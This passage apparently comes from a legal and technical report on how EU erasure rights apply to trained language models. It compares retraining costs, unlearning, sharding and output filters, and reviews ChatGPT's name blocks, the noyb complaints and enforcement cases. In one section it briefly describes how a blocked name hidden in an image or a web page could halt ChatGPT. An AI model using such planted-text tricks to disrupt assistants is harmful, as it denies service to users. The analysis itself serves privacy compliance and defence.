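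The number of operations is better supported. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the statement, the company clarified that this count includes the later training stages. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the models took considerably fewer, and that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), so other developers may pay more for a comparable model. In a comment on the forum post, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded $10^{26}$ operations, and works through a case with three times as many.

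The table uses the same chip speed and price for three sizes of training run. The fourth column shows the cost of one run a year divided by the 2,820 valid requests in the illustrative scenario.

| Operations | Chip-hours | One run | Per request, one run a year | Twelve runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ | 6.9 million | $14 million | $4,900 | $170 million |
| $10^{26}$ | 69 million | $139 million | $49,000 | $1.7 billion |
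| $3 \times 10^{26}$ | 208 million | $417 million | $148,000 | $5 billion |

These amounts leave out staff, failed runs and safety tests. A separate run of $10^{26}$ operations for each of the 2,820 requests would cost about $390 billion a year, which no company could pay.

The largest developers may be able to afford retraining if they group erasure requests. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. One $139 million run would be about 1.4% of that, and twelve a year would be about 4% of its annual spending at the current rate. In 2023, a single run at the same price would have taken almost a third of the $433 million the company spent that year. Whether retraining is disproportionately expensive therefore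 depends heavily on the developer.

Marta's share of the cost also depends on how many other people have asked. With 2,820 requests a year, her share of one training run is $49,000, but with five it is $28 million. The company with the fewest requests therefore has the strongest argument that retraining is too expensive, but it can also edit its model instead with the least harm, because five edits do much less cumulative damage than thousands.

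### Waiting for the next model

All these calculations attribute the full cost of the training run to the erasure requests, which is fair only if the company would not have trained a new model anyway.

*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the think tank CERRE, treats retraining as a last resort. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the project's supporters. According to CERRE, deleting a record before training costs practically nothing, while retraining afterwards can cost millions of dollars in compute alone. It concludes that developers should deal with personal data when they design a model, not repair the model later. But a developer that regularly trains new models can leave the record out of the next one. Although Marta's letter arrives too late for the current chatbot, the company only has to delete forty-one pages before it trains a future one. Retraining without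 her data is therefore possible, and the remaining question is how long she has to wait.

The tracking site endoflife.date gives release dates for Anthropic's four main lines of models:

| Claude line | Period | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | November 2025 to September 2026 | 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Fable | June to November 2026 | 84, 69 |
| Sonnet | September 2025 to September 2026 | 141, 133, 90 |
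| Haiku | October 2025 to October 2026 | 357 |

No new version came out within a month of the previous one. Every gap in the Opus and Fable lines was shorter than the extended three-month deadline, but a person whose data was in the Haiku model would have waited almost a year for the next version.

The real wait is longer than the gap, because a company has to settle its training data long before it releases the model. If it releases a model every $T$ days and settles the data $L$ days before each release, someone who writes on a random day waits on average

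$$\frac{T}{2} + L$$

and at most $T + L$. With 50,000 chips, the 69 million chip-hours take 58 days. If releases are 60 days apart, Marta waits 88 days on average and 118 at worst, and only about 57% of requesters get a clean model within three months. With 100,000 chips the longest wait falls to 89 days, just inside the extended deadline, but with no time for safety tests. Neither schedule would reliably meet the ordinary one-month deadline.

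A new release may also be built on an old base model, the version that exists before the later training stages. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its base models predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) dates the earliest, GPT-3.5, to 2022, which works out at roughly one base model every four months. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ, although the models are almost three years apart. Most of the progress in between came from the later stages, which a company can repeat on an old base model.

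Nesov, an outsider, guesses from published curves that OpenAI and Anthropic both go on pretraining existing models, and that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. If that is right, deleting Marta's pages before the extra training would not help her much, because that training would start from the weights that memorised them. Grasshoff and colleagues make the same point about models that learn continually, where each version depends on all the data that trained its predecessors. A regulator should therefore ask when the developer last trained from random weights, and on what data, since neither can be inferred from the release date.

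The CNIL lets a developer retrain periodically for many requests at once, and use filters in the meantime if the next run will not happen within the three months. Its guidance sets no maximum interval between runs, so a developer could read it as permission to wait a year or more. That reading would be risky, because Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay" and the CNIL's guidance does not bind other authorities.

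### Old models that stay in service

Training a new model without someone's data does not remove the data from older models that are still in use. In late November 2026, endoflife.date listed 16 Claude models as active and two more as deprecated but still working. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is due to retire in January 2027, although Anthropic has since released five newer Opus models. If Marta's chatbot company kept to a similar schedule, its newest model could be free of her address while more than a dozen older ones still gave it out.

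Companies that host other developers' models set their own retirement dates. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* gives 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Opus 5 on its platform, whereas Anthropic promises to keep the model until at least July 2027. This suggests that a year of overlap is more a service to customers than a technical necessity. A developer could offer a shorter overlap for models known to contain personal data, but would have to weigh that against the needs of customers who have built software around a particular version.

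Retiring a model doesn't delete it either. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but has promised to preserve the weights of its public models, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It hopes to make past models available again one day. Its reasons include research, some users' attachment to particular models, and the possible welfare of the models.

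Under the GDPR, storing personal data counts as processing it. If retired weights contain Marta's address, the right to erasure applies to them even though nobody can chat with the model. The company could invoke the exception for archiving and research, but only if erasing her data would seriously impair that work. It would have a stronger case if it kept one copy for a few researchers than if it planned to reopen the model to the public.

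### Published weights

A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published. The CNIL wants developers to send out updated models and encourage recipients to delete or replace older versions. This can work with twenty known business customers. With a public download, the developer doesn't know who has a copy, and anyone who wants the erased addresses has a reason to keep the old version. The GDPR doesn't apply to someone who runs the model at home for purely personal purposes.

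Other companies then build new models from the published one. Grasshoff and colleagues call these "models in the dark", because companies adapt, combine and pass on models while usually knowing only their immediate suppliers and customers. Suppose a recruitment firm adapts the chatbot company's model and sells the result to a careers website. Marta asks the website's assistant about herself and sees her conviction. She has no way to tell that two other companies handled the model first. If the website removes her data from its model, the other two companies' models still contain it.

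The careers website never had the pretraining text, so it can't retrain. It could move to a cleaned version of the original model and repeat the recruitment firm's adaptation, if the developer publishes one and the firm cooperates. Retraining an open model therefore helps only companies that know about the request and want to comply.

A developer could therefore take every reasonable step to inform other controllers, as Article 17(2) requires, while thousands of copies still contain Marta's address. The best time to protect her is before publication. In its 2024 text, the CNIL recommended leaving a reasonable period between assembling a dataset and training on it, so that people could exercise their rights first. If a developer plans to publish its weights, such a period would probably protect people more than any later retraining. Few people would use it, though, because most do not know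 that their data is in the set.

### Learning from an old model

Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote, and Grasshoff and colleagues note that companies sometimes reuse a model's outputs for further training. Developers sometimes train a new model to imitate an old one, which is called distillation. Nesov suspects that some of the 2026 Claude models learned in part from a larger one.

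This can undo a careful deletion. Suppose the chatbot company had its old model rewrite millions of web pages as cleaner text, and Marta's directory entries were among them. The engineers delete the forty original pages, but the rewritten ones still contain her address. If $D$ is the original training data, $D_f$ her pages, $A$ the training procedure and $G$ the text that the old model generated, the company has trained its new model on

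$$(D \setminus D_f) \cup G\big(A(D)\big)$$

The second part depends on $D_f$, so this isn't retraining without her data in the strict sense.

The risk depends on what text the old model generated. A million arithmetic exercises are very unlikely to mention Marta. Rewritten news articles are riskier, especially because they could reveal her conviction in a paraphrase that a search for the newspaper's wording would miss. The company can search the generated text for names and addresses on its exclusion list. Generating the text again with a model that was not trained on her pages would be safer but slower.

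### Retraining only a part

Researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed for exact erasure by limiting how much of a model each document can influence. The best-known method, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, and Aggregated training), was published in 2021. Engineers split the training data into shards and train a separate model on each. The system answers a question by taking a vote or an average of all the models' outputs. To erase a document, the engineers delete it and retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

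Developers who train a separate model on each shard of the data can save copies of each model during training. To erase a document, they restart from the last copy made before training reached it. If a model reads its shard once in a fixed order, they repeat half of its training on average. With 100 shards and $10^{26}$ operations in total, retraining one shard's model costs about $1.4 million, or $0.7 million with saved copies.

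The saving shrinks quickly when the documents are scattered. If $m$ documents fall into the shards at random, the expected share of shards to retrain is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{m}$$

With 100 shards, the company would retrain 1% of them to erase Marta's court report alone but 34% to erase all forty-one of her pages. A monthly batch of 235 items from different pages would touch 91% of the shards, so the company would retrain nearly everything. Engineers could reduce the retraining by putting directory sites and court reports, which attract many requests, into a few shards, so that most erasures would affect only those.

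Accuracy is a bigger obstacle for a chatbot. The original tests of SISA mainly used classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Many classifiers still do well with a fraction of the data, and a vote among them corrects some of their errors. Language models get much of their ability from the volume of text they train on, and each of the 100 models would see only 1% of it. If none of them can write a working program, averaging their predictions is unlikely to produce one. Every answer would also require running all 100. The company could train one large model to imitate the group, but every shard would then influence the same set of weights, and the next erasure would require training that model again.

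Splitting works better for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Here the simplest exact method is to repeat the fine-tuning without the person's data, which takes a small fraction of the computing power needed for pretraining. A bank that fine-tuned a model on customer letters could often do this within a month.

If the bank has many separate sets of letters, it can avoid even that by merging models, an approach that researchers extended to large numbers of fine-tuned models in 2025. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model $\theta_0$ for each of its $N$ branches and records how far each copy moved, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$. The merged model is

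$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau_i$$

To erase everything from one branch, the bank leaves out that branch's $\tau_i$ and averages the rest. The result is exact, because no other branch's copy ever trained on those letters. To erase a single customer, it fine-tunes one branch's copy again and repeats the merge.

Averaging reduces accuracy because, with 500 branches, the merged change includes only one five-hundredth of each copy's change, and changes from different branches can cancel out. The bank can recover some of the lost accuracy by applying only selected parts of the merged change for each branch, as long as it selects them without using the other branches' letters. Otherwise, a deletion in one branch would require new calculations for all of them.

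Merging also leaves the base model $\theta_0$ unchanged. If Marta is a customer of the bank, it can remove her letters exactly, but its chatbot could still give out her old address, because the base model learned it from the forty directories.

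## Filtering outputs, alone and as a stopgap

Marta has a job interview next week, and no retraining schedule can produce a model without her data by then. As soon as this afternoon, a filter could stop the chatbot from giving out her address. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, so it is quick to add and doesn't degrade the model, but her data stays in the weights.

### How filters work

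The simplest filter checks each answer against a list of names, addresses or other strings before the user sees it. If it finds a match, it replaces the answer with a fixed reply. *GUARD* (2025), a paper on suppressing data while a model generates text, gives the example "I'm not sure". A small classifier or a large language model can also do the check, and might recognise that "the woman at number 14" means Marta.

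A filter can work without a list of people by following a general rule, such as removing any home address that appears next to a private person's name. Named entity recognition software, which picks out names of people and places in text, can find these passages and replace the details with a placeholder.

A company can also add an instruction to every prompt. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) told several models to answer as if they had never come across the Harry Potter books. This halved a small Llama 2 model's score on a measure of familiarity with the books. GPT-4 followed the instruction better than any of the Llama 2 models, including those that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the books.

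The instruction also affected unrelated questions. The small model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing among its four options. On questions about the invented authors in TOFU, a one-line instruction didn't change the answers at all. Instructions also get longer with every request. If each request took 30 tokens, 610 people would add about 18,000 tokens to every question. A user who got the chatbot to reveal its instructions would have the whole list.

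A lookup table avoids most of that. Ren and colleagues describe systems that keep the forgotten material in a separate store and search it for each question. If something matches, the system adds a confidentiality instruction for that question only. But the store then holds the material that people asked the company to erase.

### Why the damage does not compound

Let $y$ be the model's answer to a question $x$, and let $c(x,y)$ equal 1 when the filter finds a match. The user receives

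$$\begin{cases} \text{a fixed reply} & \text{if } c(x,y)=1 \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

The weights $\theta$ stay the same after any number of requests. An ordinary answer gets worse only if the filter blocks it by mistake. If entry $i$ on the list wrongly blocks a share $f_i$ of ordinary questions, the total for $n$ entries is at most

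$$f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n$$

If the company accepts wrongly blocking 5% of ordinary questions and adds 2,820 entries in a year, each entry can block at most about one ordinary question in 56,000, or 0.0018%. An effect of that size was too small to measure for an edit, but engineers can measure it for a new entry by running the entry against old conversations and counting the matches. If an entry blocks too much, they can delete it and the chatbot works as before.

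Adding an entry to a filter takes a few minutes of staff time, and looking up a string takes almost no compute. A filter that uses a language model needs more compute because the model has to read every answer, but most of that compute depends on how many questions users ask, not on how many people have requested erasure.

### Leakage and wrongful blocking

Thaker and colleagues measured how often filters fail to hide 2, 10 or 20 of TOFU's 200 invented authors when the model has memorised the answers about all of them. The name-matching filter searched for the hidden authors' names, and two of the others asked a language model whether the text contained information about any hidden author.

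| Filter | Questions about hidden authors that got through (2 / 10 / 20 authors) | Other questions wrongly blocked (2 / 10 / 20 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| Name matching | 0% / 6% / 8% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4 | 5% / 2.5% / 7.8% | 0.2% / 0.4% / 0.5% |
| Llama 2 with a trained classifier | 3% / 1% / 3% | 1% / 1% / 7% |
| Llama 2 without further training | 17.5% / 0.5% / 7.5% | 24.7% / 90.1% / 78.8% |

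With 20 hidden authors, name matching let through about 32 of 400 questions, presumably because some of the texts it checked didn't contain the author's full name. An answer such as "She moved there nine years ago" would get past a list of names in the same way. A weak model can also make a very poor filter. The untrained Llama 2 model blocked most of the questions it should have let through. These are early results, and a current model would probably judge better than GPT-4 did in 2024.

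The test was also easy in some respects. The invented authors had no namesakes for the filter to block by mistake, and Thaker and colleagues assumed that users would ask plain questions and not try to trick the system. They cite work in which attackers got past filters, and other work suggesting that filters may be harder to get past than the model's own training. The longest list had 20 names, far fewer than a year's requests.

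Even if a filter wrongly blocked only 0.5% of answers, a chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day would refuse 500,000 of them. A simple string search could first pick out the few answers that mention a listed person, so that the language model only has to judge those.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024 people noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". According to 404 Media, typing the name anywhere in a prompt produced an error message and ended the chat. The same thing happened when someone asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, which suggests that the filter checked ChatGPT's answers as well as users' prompts.

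Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first. ChatGPT had falsely said that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the wrongdoing. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false claims about him. Turley, a law professor, had written about a harassment scandal that ChatGPT invented about him, but said OpenAI never contacted him. Ars Technica inferred that the other blocks also followed complaints, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

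OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted the block. Hundreds or thousands of people may share the name. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The block also let strangers interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint type inside an image of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A website could have put a blocked name in its text to keep ChatGPT from reading the page.

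Most of these problems came from blocking a name alone. A filter for Marta could look for her name together with the old street, or with any mention of a criminal record. Her namesakes could then use the chatbot normally, and so could Marta if she wanted help with her CV. Such a filter is harder to build, because an answer can refer to a criminal record in many different ways.

The blocks also didn't cover OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies build on its models, so any app that used the API could still write the names. The CNIL expects a provider either to run filters itself or to give its customers the means to run them and make sure they do. The provider can't ensure that filters are in place once anyone can download the model's weights, and Thaker and colleagues note that unlearning may be pointless by then too.

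### A list of people who asked to be forgotten

Marta's entry in a blocklist would have to contain her name and some indication of what to hide, so a leak would reveal who had asked for erasure and what kind of information they wanted hidden. The company could store each name as a code computed with a secret key, and have the filter convert the names in each answer the same way before comparing them. A thief who took the codes without the key could not read the names or test guesses against them.

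People who use the chatbot can still discover which names are blocked. In 2024, people on Reddit and social media found most of the known blocked names in ChatGPT by trying names and sharing the results. An employer who asks about two candidates and gets an error for one learns something about that candidate. The CNIL also warns that blocking a person can make it easier to infer that the model's training data included them.

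For this reason the CNIL prefers general rules to a list of people who have exercised their rights. If the chatbot never gives out private people's home addresses, a refusal to give Marta's reveals nothing about her. General rules also protect people who have never heard of the chatbot. They work less well for her conviction, because a rule against mentioning anyone's criminal record would also block answers to ordinary questions about politicians and famous trials. The company could limit that rule to people with no public role, but the filter would then have to identify them.

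### What developers do now

OpenAI offers a form for removing personal data. When a Norwegian user complained in 2025, the company pointed to its Privacy Center, where people can ask for corrections and deletions. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes in more detail how OpenAI handles such requests. It concerns a person in the Netherlands who had asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data in its training sets and was unhappy with the answer.

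OpenAI's reply of October 2024 didn't satisfy them either. In a second letter, in November, it explained that its training data doesn't link information to identities and has no index like a search engine's. It could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, and found no instance of this person's, but such a search would not find every passage about them. It also promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The Data Protection Commission then asked the person to say if they were dissatisfied with the outcome. It heard nothing more, so under Irish law the complaint counted as withdrawn. The case therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI's answer was enough.

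A search for Marta's email address would find little, because the forty directories list her street and the newspaper printed only her name. She would do better to send her old street address and the links.

Meta also uses output filters. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), Meta paused its plan to train on European users' public posts in June 2024 after the Data Protection Commission intervened. When it resumed in May 2025, its safeguards included output filtering, de-identified data and a better way to object.

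### The complaints against OpenAI

The privacy group noyb has challenged this approach twice. The first case concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts containing his name only by blocking all information about him.

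That was a fair description of a name filter, but a language model could check each answer for a date of birth next to his name and remove only that. OpenAI may have considered this too cumbersome or unreliable in 2024, but that explanation would be harder to accept from a large developer today.

The second complaint came from Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. All of that was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. In its *Complaint* (2025), noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about him. noyb also asked for a temporary limit on processing his data and suggested a fine.

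ChatGPT later stopped telling this story, and noyb links the change to an update that made it search the web when someone asks about a person. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb argues that this is not enough, because the GDPR applies to data a company keeps internally as much as to data it shares, so companies cannot hide false information from users while still processing it. noyb adds that Holmen could be sure the output was gone only if OpenAI retrained the whole model. The fine-tuning noyb asked the authority to order would not give him that certainty, and if everyone in his position got the same remedy, the model would be edited many times.

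Neither case has produced a decision. The Austrian authority, which received the first complaint, concluded that the case was not for it alone to decide, and by January 2025 the complaint was with the Data Protection Commission, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The group's list of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, showed it still pending after two years and five months. The Data Protection Commission had also taken the lead on Holmen's complaint by June 2025, and noyb still listed that one as pending about twenty months after filing it. A lawyer for either side could also dispute whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all, a question Jansen raises in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, published in October 2026.

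Because both complaints concern false statements, they are poor tests of noyb's argument about internal data. The argument applies much better to Marta's address.

### Does a filter satisfy Article 17?

If model weights don't contain personal data, as the Hamburg authority holds, deleting the pages and adding a filter would be enough. The question is harder if the weights do contain Marta's data.

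The best legal argument for filtering is that the CJEU accepts delisting, which is also suppression. On the practical side, Thaker and colleagues point out that researchers have not shown that fine-tuning protects against recovery of the data any better than filtering does. Later experiments with further training and compression support this point. For users who can only ask questions, a good filter and a good edit to the model can give the same result.

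The CNIL has moved towards this view. Its 2024 guidance on models relied on retraining, but the 2026 version accepts output filters, temporarily or permanently, where retraining is disproportionate. The controller has to show that the filter is effective and that people cannot get round it. None of the filters that Thaker and colleagues tested with 10 or 20 names would meet that standard, since all of them let some questions through, even from users who weren't trying to get past them.

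The case against filtering is that the company still has the data, and Article 17 requires erasure. Even the relatively lenient CNIL doesn't treat filtering as erasure, since it describes filters as acting on a model's effects without deleting data from it. The CNIL excuses the company from erasing the data because of the cost, but the text of Article 17 contains no such exception. Marta's data would also remain exposed to anyone who stole the weights and to any engineer who switched off the filter.

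Under current law, the stronger argument is that a filter alone does not satisfy an erasure request, because the model still contains the data it memorised. A filter still reduces the harm while the company works on erasure. A company that uses a filter until its next training run has a good defence before the CNIL and a less certain one before other authorities. Proposals to change EU law would accept suppression in some cases, but a company can't rely on them yet.

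### A schedule for Marta's request

The chatbot company can combine the methods so that each covers for the delay or weakness of another.

| When | What the company does | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Within days of her letter | Blocks her old address and conviction in every product and every model version | Both remain in the stored pages, and possibly in the weights |
| Within one month | Deletes the forty-one pages and all copies, adds her to the exclusion list, and replies | Possibly the weights |
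| At the next training run from random weights | Trains without her pages, tests the new model and moves users to it | Older models still in service |
| Every two months, only for a model that must stay in service | Unlearns all confirmed requests in one batch | Possible traces that tests miss, so the filter stays on |

The filter comes first because it doesn't depend on finding out what the model has memorised. It should also cover answers that the chatbot takes from a web search, because the directories may still be online. Before switching it on, engineers should test it with rephrased questions, questions in other languages and questions about people who share Marta's name. They should repeat those tests whenever a model changes.

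In its reply, the company should explain what it has erased and what it has only hidden. The CNIL recommends telling people whether the company has treated their request as one about the training data or the model, especially when deleting the data won't change the model straight away. The company should also give Marta the expected date of the next clean model and tell her she can complain to a supervisory authority.

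In the earlier example of releases 60 days apart, the clean model could arrive about four weeks after the extended deadline, so the filter has to cover those weeks.

Some models will have no clean replacement for a year or more, perhaps because the company has promised customers a stable version. Only here is unlearning worth the risk. The company can collect requests for two months and use the third to edit and test, which keeps the oldest request within the extended deadline. In the illustrative scenario, that makes six edits a year of about 470 items each. If the company accepts a total loss of 5%, each edit may cost

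$$1 - 0.95^{1/6} \approx 0.85\%$$

of the model's utility, which is about twice the allowance for a monthly batch. Testing each item first would shrink the batches, because the model will not have memorised many of them. If the utility loss exceeds the limit, the company can restore the previous copy and rely on the filter until it can replace the model, but it should tell the people affected that their data is still there.

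Once the company has deleted the last model trained on Marta's pages, it can take her off the blocklist, but she stays on the exclusion list for future web crawls.

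## What authorities can order and how EU law may change

If the chatbot company ignores this schedule, Marta can complain to a supervisory authority or take the company to court. The GDPR allows severe remedies, but authorities have rarely used them on trained models. EU lawmakers are negotiating rules that would let developers leave some data in the weights.

### Orders and fines

Article 58 of the GDPR gives every supervisory authority the same powers. An authority can demand information and access to a company's data and equipment, so it could insist on tests inside the model. If it finds a breach, it can:

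- order the company to comply with a person's request;
- order the company to bring its processing into line with the GDPR, in a specified way and by a specified date;
- order the company to erase data and to tell those who received them;
- restrict or ban the processing, temporarily or for good;
- fine the company, on top of these measures or instead of them.

An order with deadlines suits a trained model best. An authority could give the company a few days to install a filter, a month to delete the stored pages, and a later deadline for withdrawing the last model trained on them. A ban is cruder because it takes the chatbot away from everyone in the country.

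Article 83 caps fines for violating people's rights. For a company with a worldwide annual turnover of $T$ million euros, the maximum in millions of euros is

$$\max(20,\; 0.04\,T)$$

so the percentage matters only above a turnover of 500 million. If one training run costs about $139 million, as estimated earlier, the maximum fine exceeds the cost of a run only for a company with a turnover above roughly $3.5 billion. A smaller developer would pay less for the largest possible fine than for retraining. But paying the fine doesn't end the duty to erase. Ignoring an authority's order is a separate breach with the same maximum, and some countries add daily penalties. In France these can reach €100,000 a day, or about €36.5 million a year.

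The company's efforts count for more in enforcement decisions than they do under Article 17. When setting a fine, an authority has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, what the company did to limit the harm and how well it had designed its systems. The CJEU held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that authorities can fine only intentional or negligent breaches. In *Land Hessen* (2024), where a savings bank had already disciplined an employee for looking at a customer's records, the court held that an authority need not take corrective measures that would not be appropriate, necessary or proportionate.

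These rulings support the CNIL's leniency better than Article 17 does. An authority could find that the company breached Marta's right and still accept a filter and a firm date for a clean model, without fining the company. Marta can also sue the company directly under Article 79. A judge who finds that Article 17 requires erasure probably has less freedom than an authority to leave the data in place.

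### Deleting a whole model

According to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, if a developer trained a model unlawfully, authorities can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. They have to consider whether the order is proportionate, and can take into account alternatives such as retraining.

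An authority would struggle to defend ordering the deletion of a chatbot that millions of people use just because it contains one old address. Such an order becomes more plausible if the developer had no valid legal basis for training or has ignored thousands of requests.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already made companies delete models:

- **Everalbum (2021).** This photo app had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete the photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with them.
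- **WW (2022).** The company formerly called Weight Watchers had collected data from children as young as eight through a diet app without proper parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.
- **Rite Aid (2023).** The pharmacy chain's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It had to delete the images and the algorithms built on them, and accept a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

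These orders avoid the problem of checking whether an edit worked. The FTC did not have to find any one person's data in the weights, because the companies had to delete everything that came from the tainted data. That is tolerable for a narrow facial recognition system, but the same approach would require deleting an entire general chatbot over a tiny share of its training text. All three cases also ended in settlements, so no court had to decide whether deletion was proportionate.

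The closest European precedent for an order about a single person is from 2021, when the Hamburg data protection authority told Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition searches of photos from the web, to delete the mathematical code it had computed from one man's face. But Clearview stored that code as a separate record, so complying was more like deleting a database row than editing a language model.

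### Italy's case against OpenAI

The Italian authority, the Garante, has gone furthest against a language model developer. In March 2023 it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The Garante lifted the ban after setting conditions, including a requirement that people be able to have false statements about them corrected or, if correction was technically unfeasible, erased. OpenAI replied that it couldn't yet correct inaccuracies and offered erasure instead.

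In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, failed to inform people properly, failed to report a data breach and lacked adequate age checks. It also ordered a six-month publicity campaign to tell Italians how to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate because it was nearly twenty times the company's Italian revenue over the period concerned.

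The Garante did not order OpenAI to delete or edit a model, although it found fault with how the company trained one. It referred the case to the Irish Data Protection Commission, which became the lead authority after OpenAI set up its European headquarters in Dublin. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026, so the best-known European penalty over a language model will stand only if Italy's highest court restores it.

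Ireland's own action against X followed a similar pattern. In August 2024 the Data Protection Commission went to the High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop using the posts, and the case ended the next month when X made that commitment permanent. The court made no order about versions of Grok that X had already trained.

Neither the FTC nor any EU data protection authority has yet published a decision ordering a developer to erase a large language model or unlearn someone's data from it. The nearest equivalent is a copyright case, *GEMA v OpenAI*, in which the Munich court prohibited OpenAI from continuing to reproduce the nine songs' lyrics in its models. In effect, this requires OpenAI to remove the lyrics from the weights. The judgment was open to appeal and didn't prescribe a technical method.

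An authority that ordered a company to unlearn data would have to specify a method or accept an inconclusive test, and it would be partly responsible if the edit damaged the model. It can avoid both problems by telling the company to retire the model by a certain date.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the AI part, which postponed deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026. Member states, the European Parliament and the Commission still have to agree on the data part, which would amend the GDPR.

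The most relevant proposal for erasure concerns what the GDPR calls special categories of data, such as information about someone's health, religion, politics or sex life. Article 9 prohibits processing these data unless an exception applies. A developer that collects billions of web pages will collect some of these data, so a strict reading could make nearly all web-scale training unlawful. The Commission proposed a new exception for AI in Article 9(2)(k), with conditions in a new Article 9(5). According to a Council of the EU note to member states, the exception applies only to developers that do not aim to process sensitive data but end up with some.

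Under the conditions, a developer must first take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it still finds such data in its datasets or model, it must remove them. If removal takes disproportionate effort, it must instead keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The recitals, which explain the law but are not themselves binding, give the example of re-engineering a model to remove memorised data.

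The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has tightened these conditions. The table shows what each version would require.

| Version | If the developer finds sensitive data | When it may leave them in the model | What it must then prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Remove them | Removal takes disproportionate effort | Use in outputs, disclosure, access by third parties |
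| Draft Council mandate, 22 June 2026 | Erase them without undue delay | Erasure is technically impossible or takes "manifestly disproportionate effort" | The same, plus further processing and processing for other purposes |
| Agreed Council mandate, 21 October 2026, as Cornelißen summarises it | Delete them | Deletion is technically impossible | Appearance in outputs, transfer to third parties |

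The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) contains the Commission's wording, and its *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) contains the June wording. Under the June draft, a company would also have to document its assessment and monitor whether its protective measures work. The exception would cover only "incidental and residual" data, not data that users type into a chatbot. An earlier revision under the Cypriot presidency already excluded data from prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

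Most cases could depend on whether the final law excuses developers only when deletion is "technically impossible" or also when it would take "disproportionate effort". Retraining is expensive, but a developer that still has its training data can always do it, so deletion would rarely be technically impossible. If impossibility were the only excuse, the exception would mainly help companies that adapted someone else's model or no longer have the original text. Cornelißen's one-sentence summary may have left out disproportionate effort, which the June draft included as an alternative.

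The June draft's ban on "further processing" could also defeat the purpose of the exception. A chatbot uses the weights that encode the data for every answer, even one unrelated to that data. Read literally, the ban would let the company keep the model only if it stopped running it. The recital points to a narrower reading, because it highlights using the data to infer outputs and disclosing them, but a company would prefer to have that reading written into the article itself.

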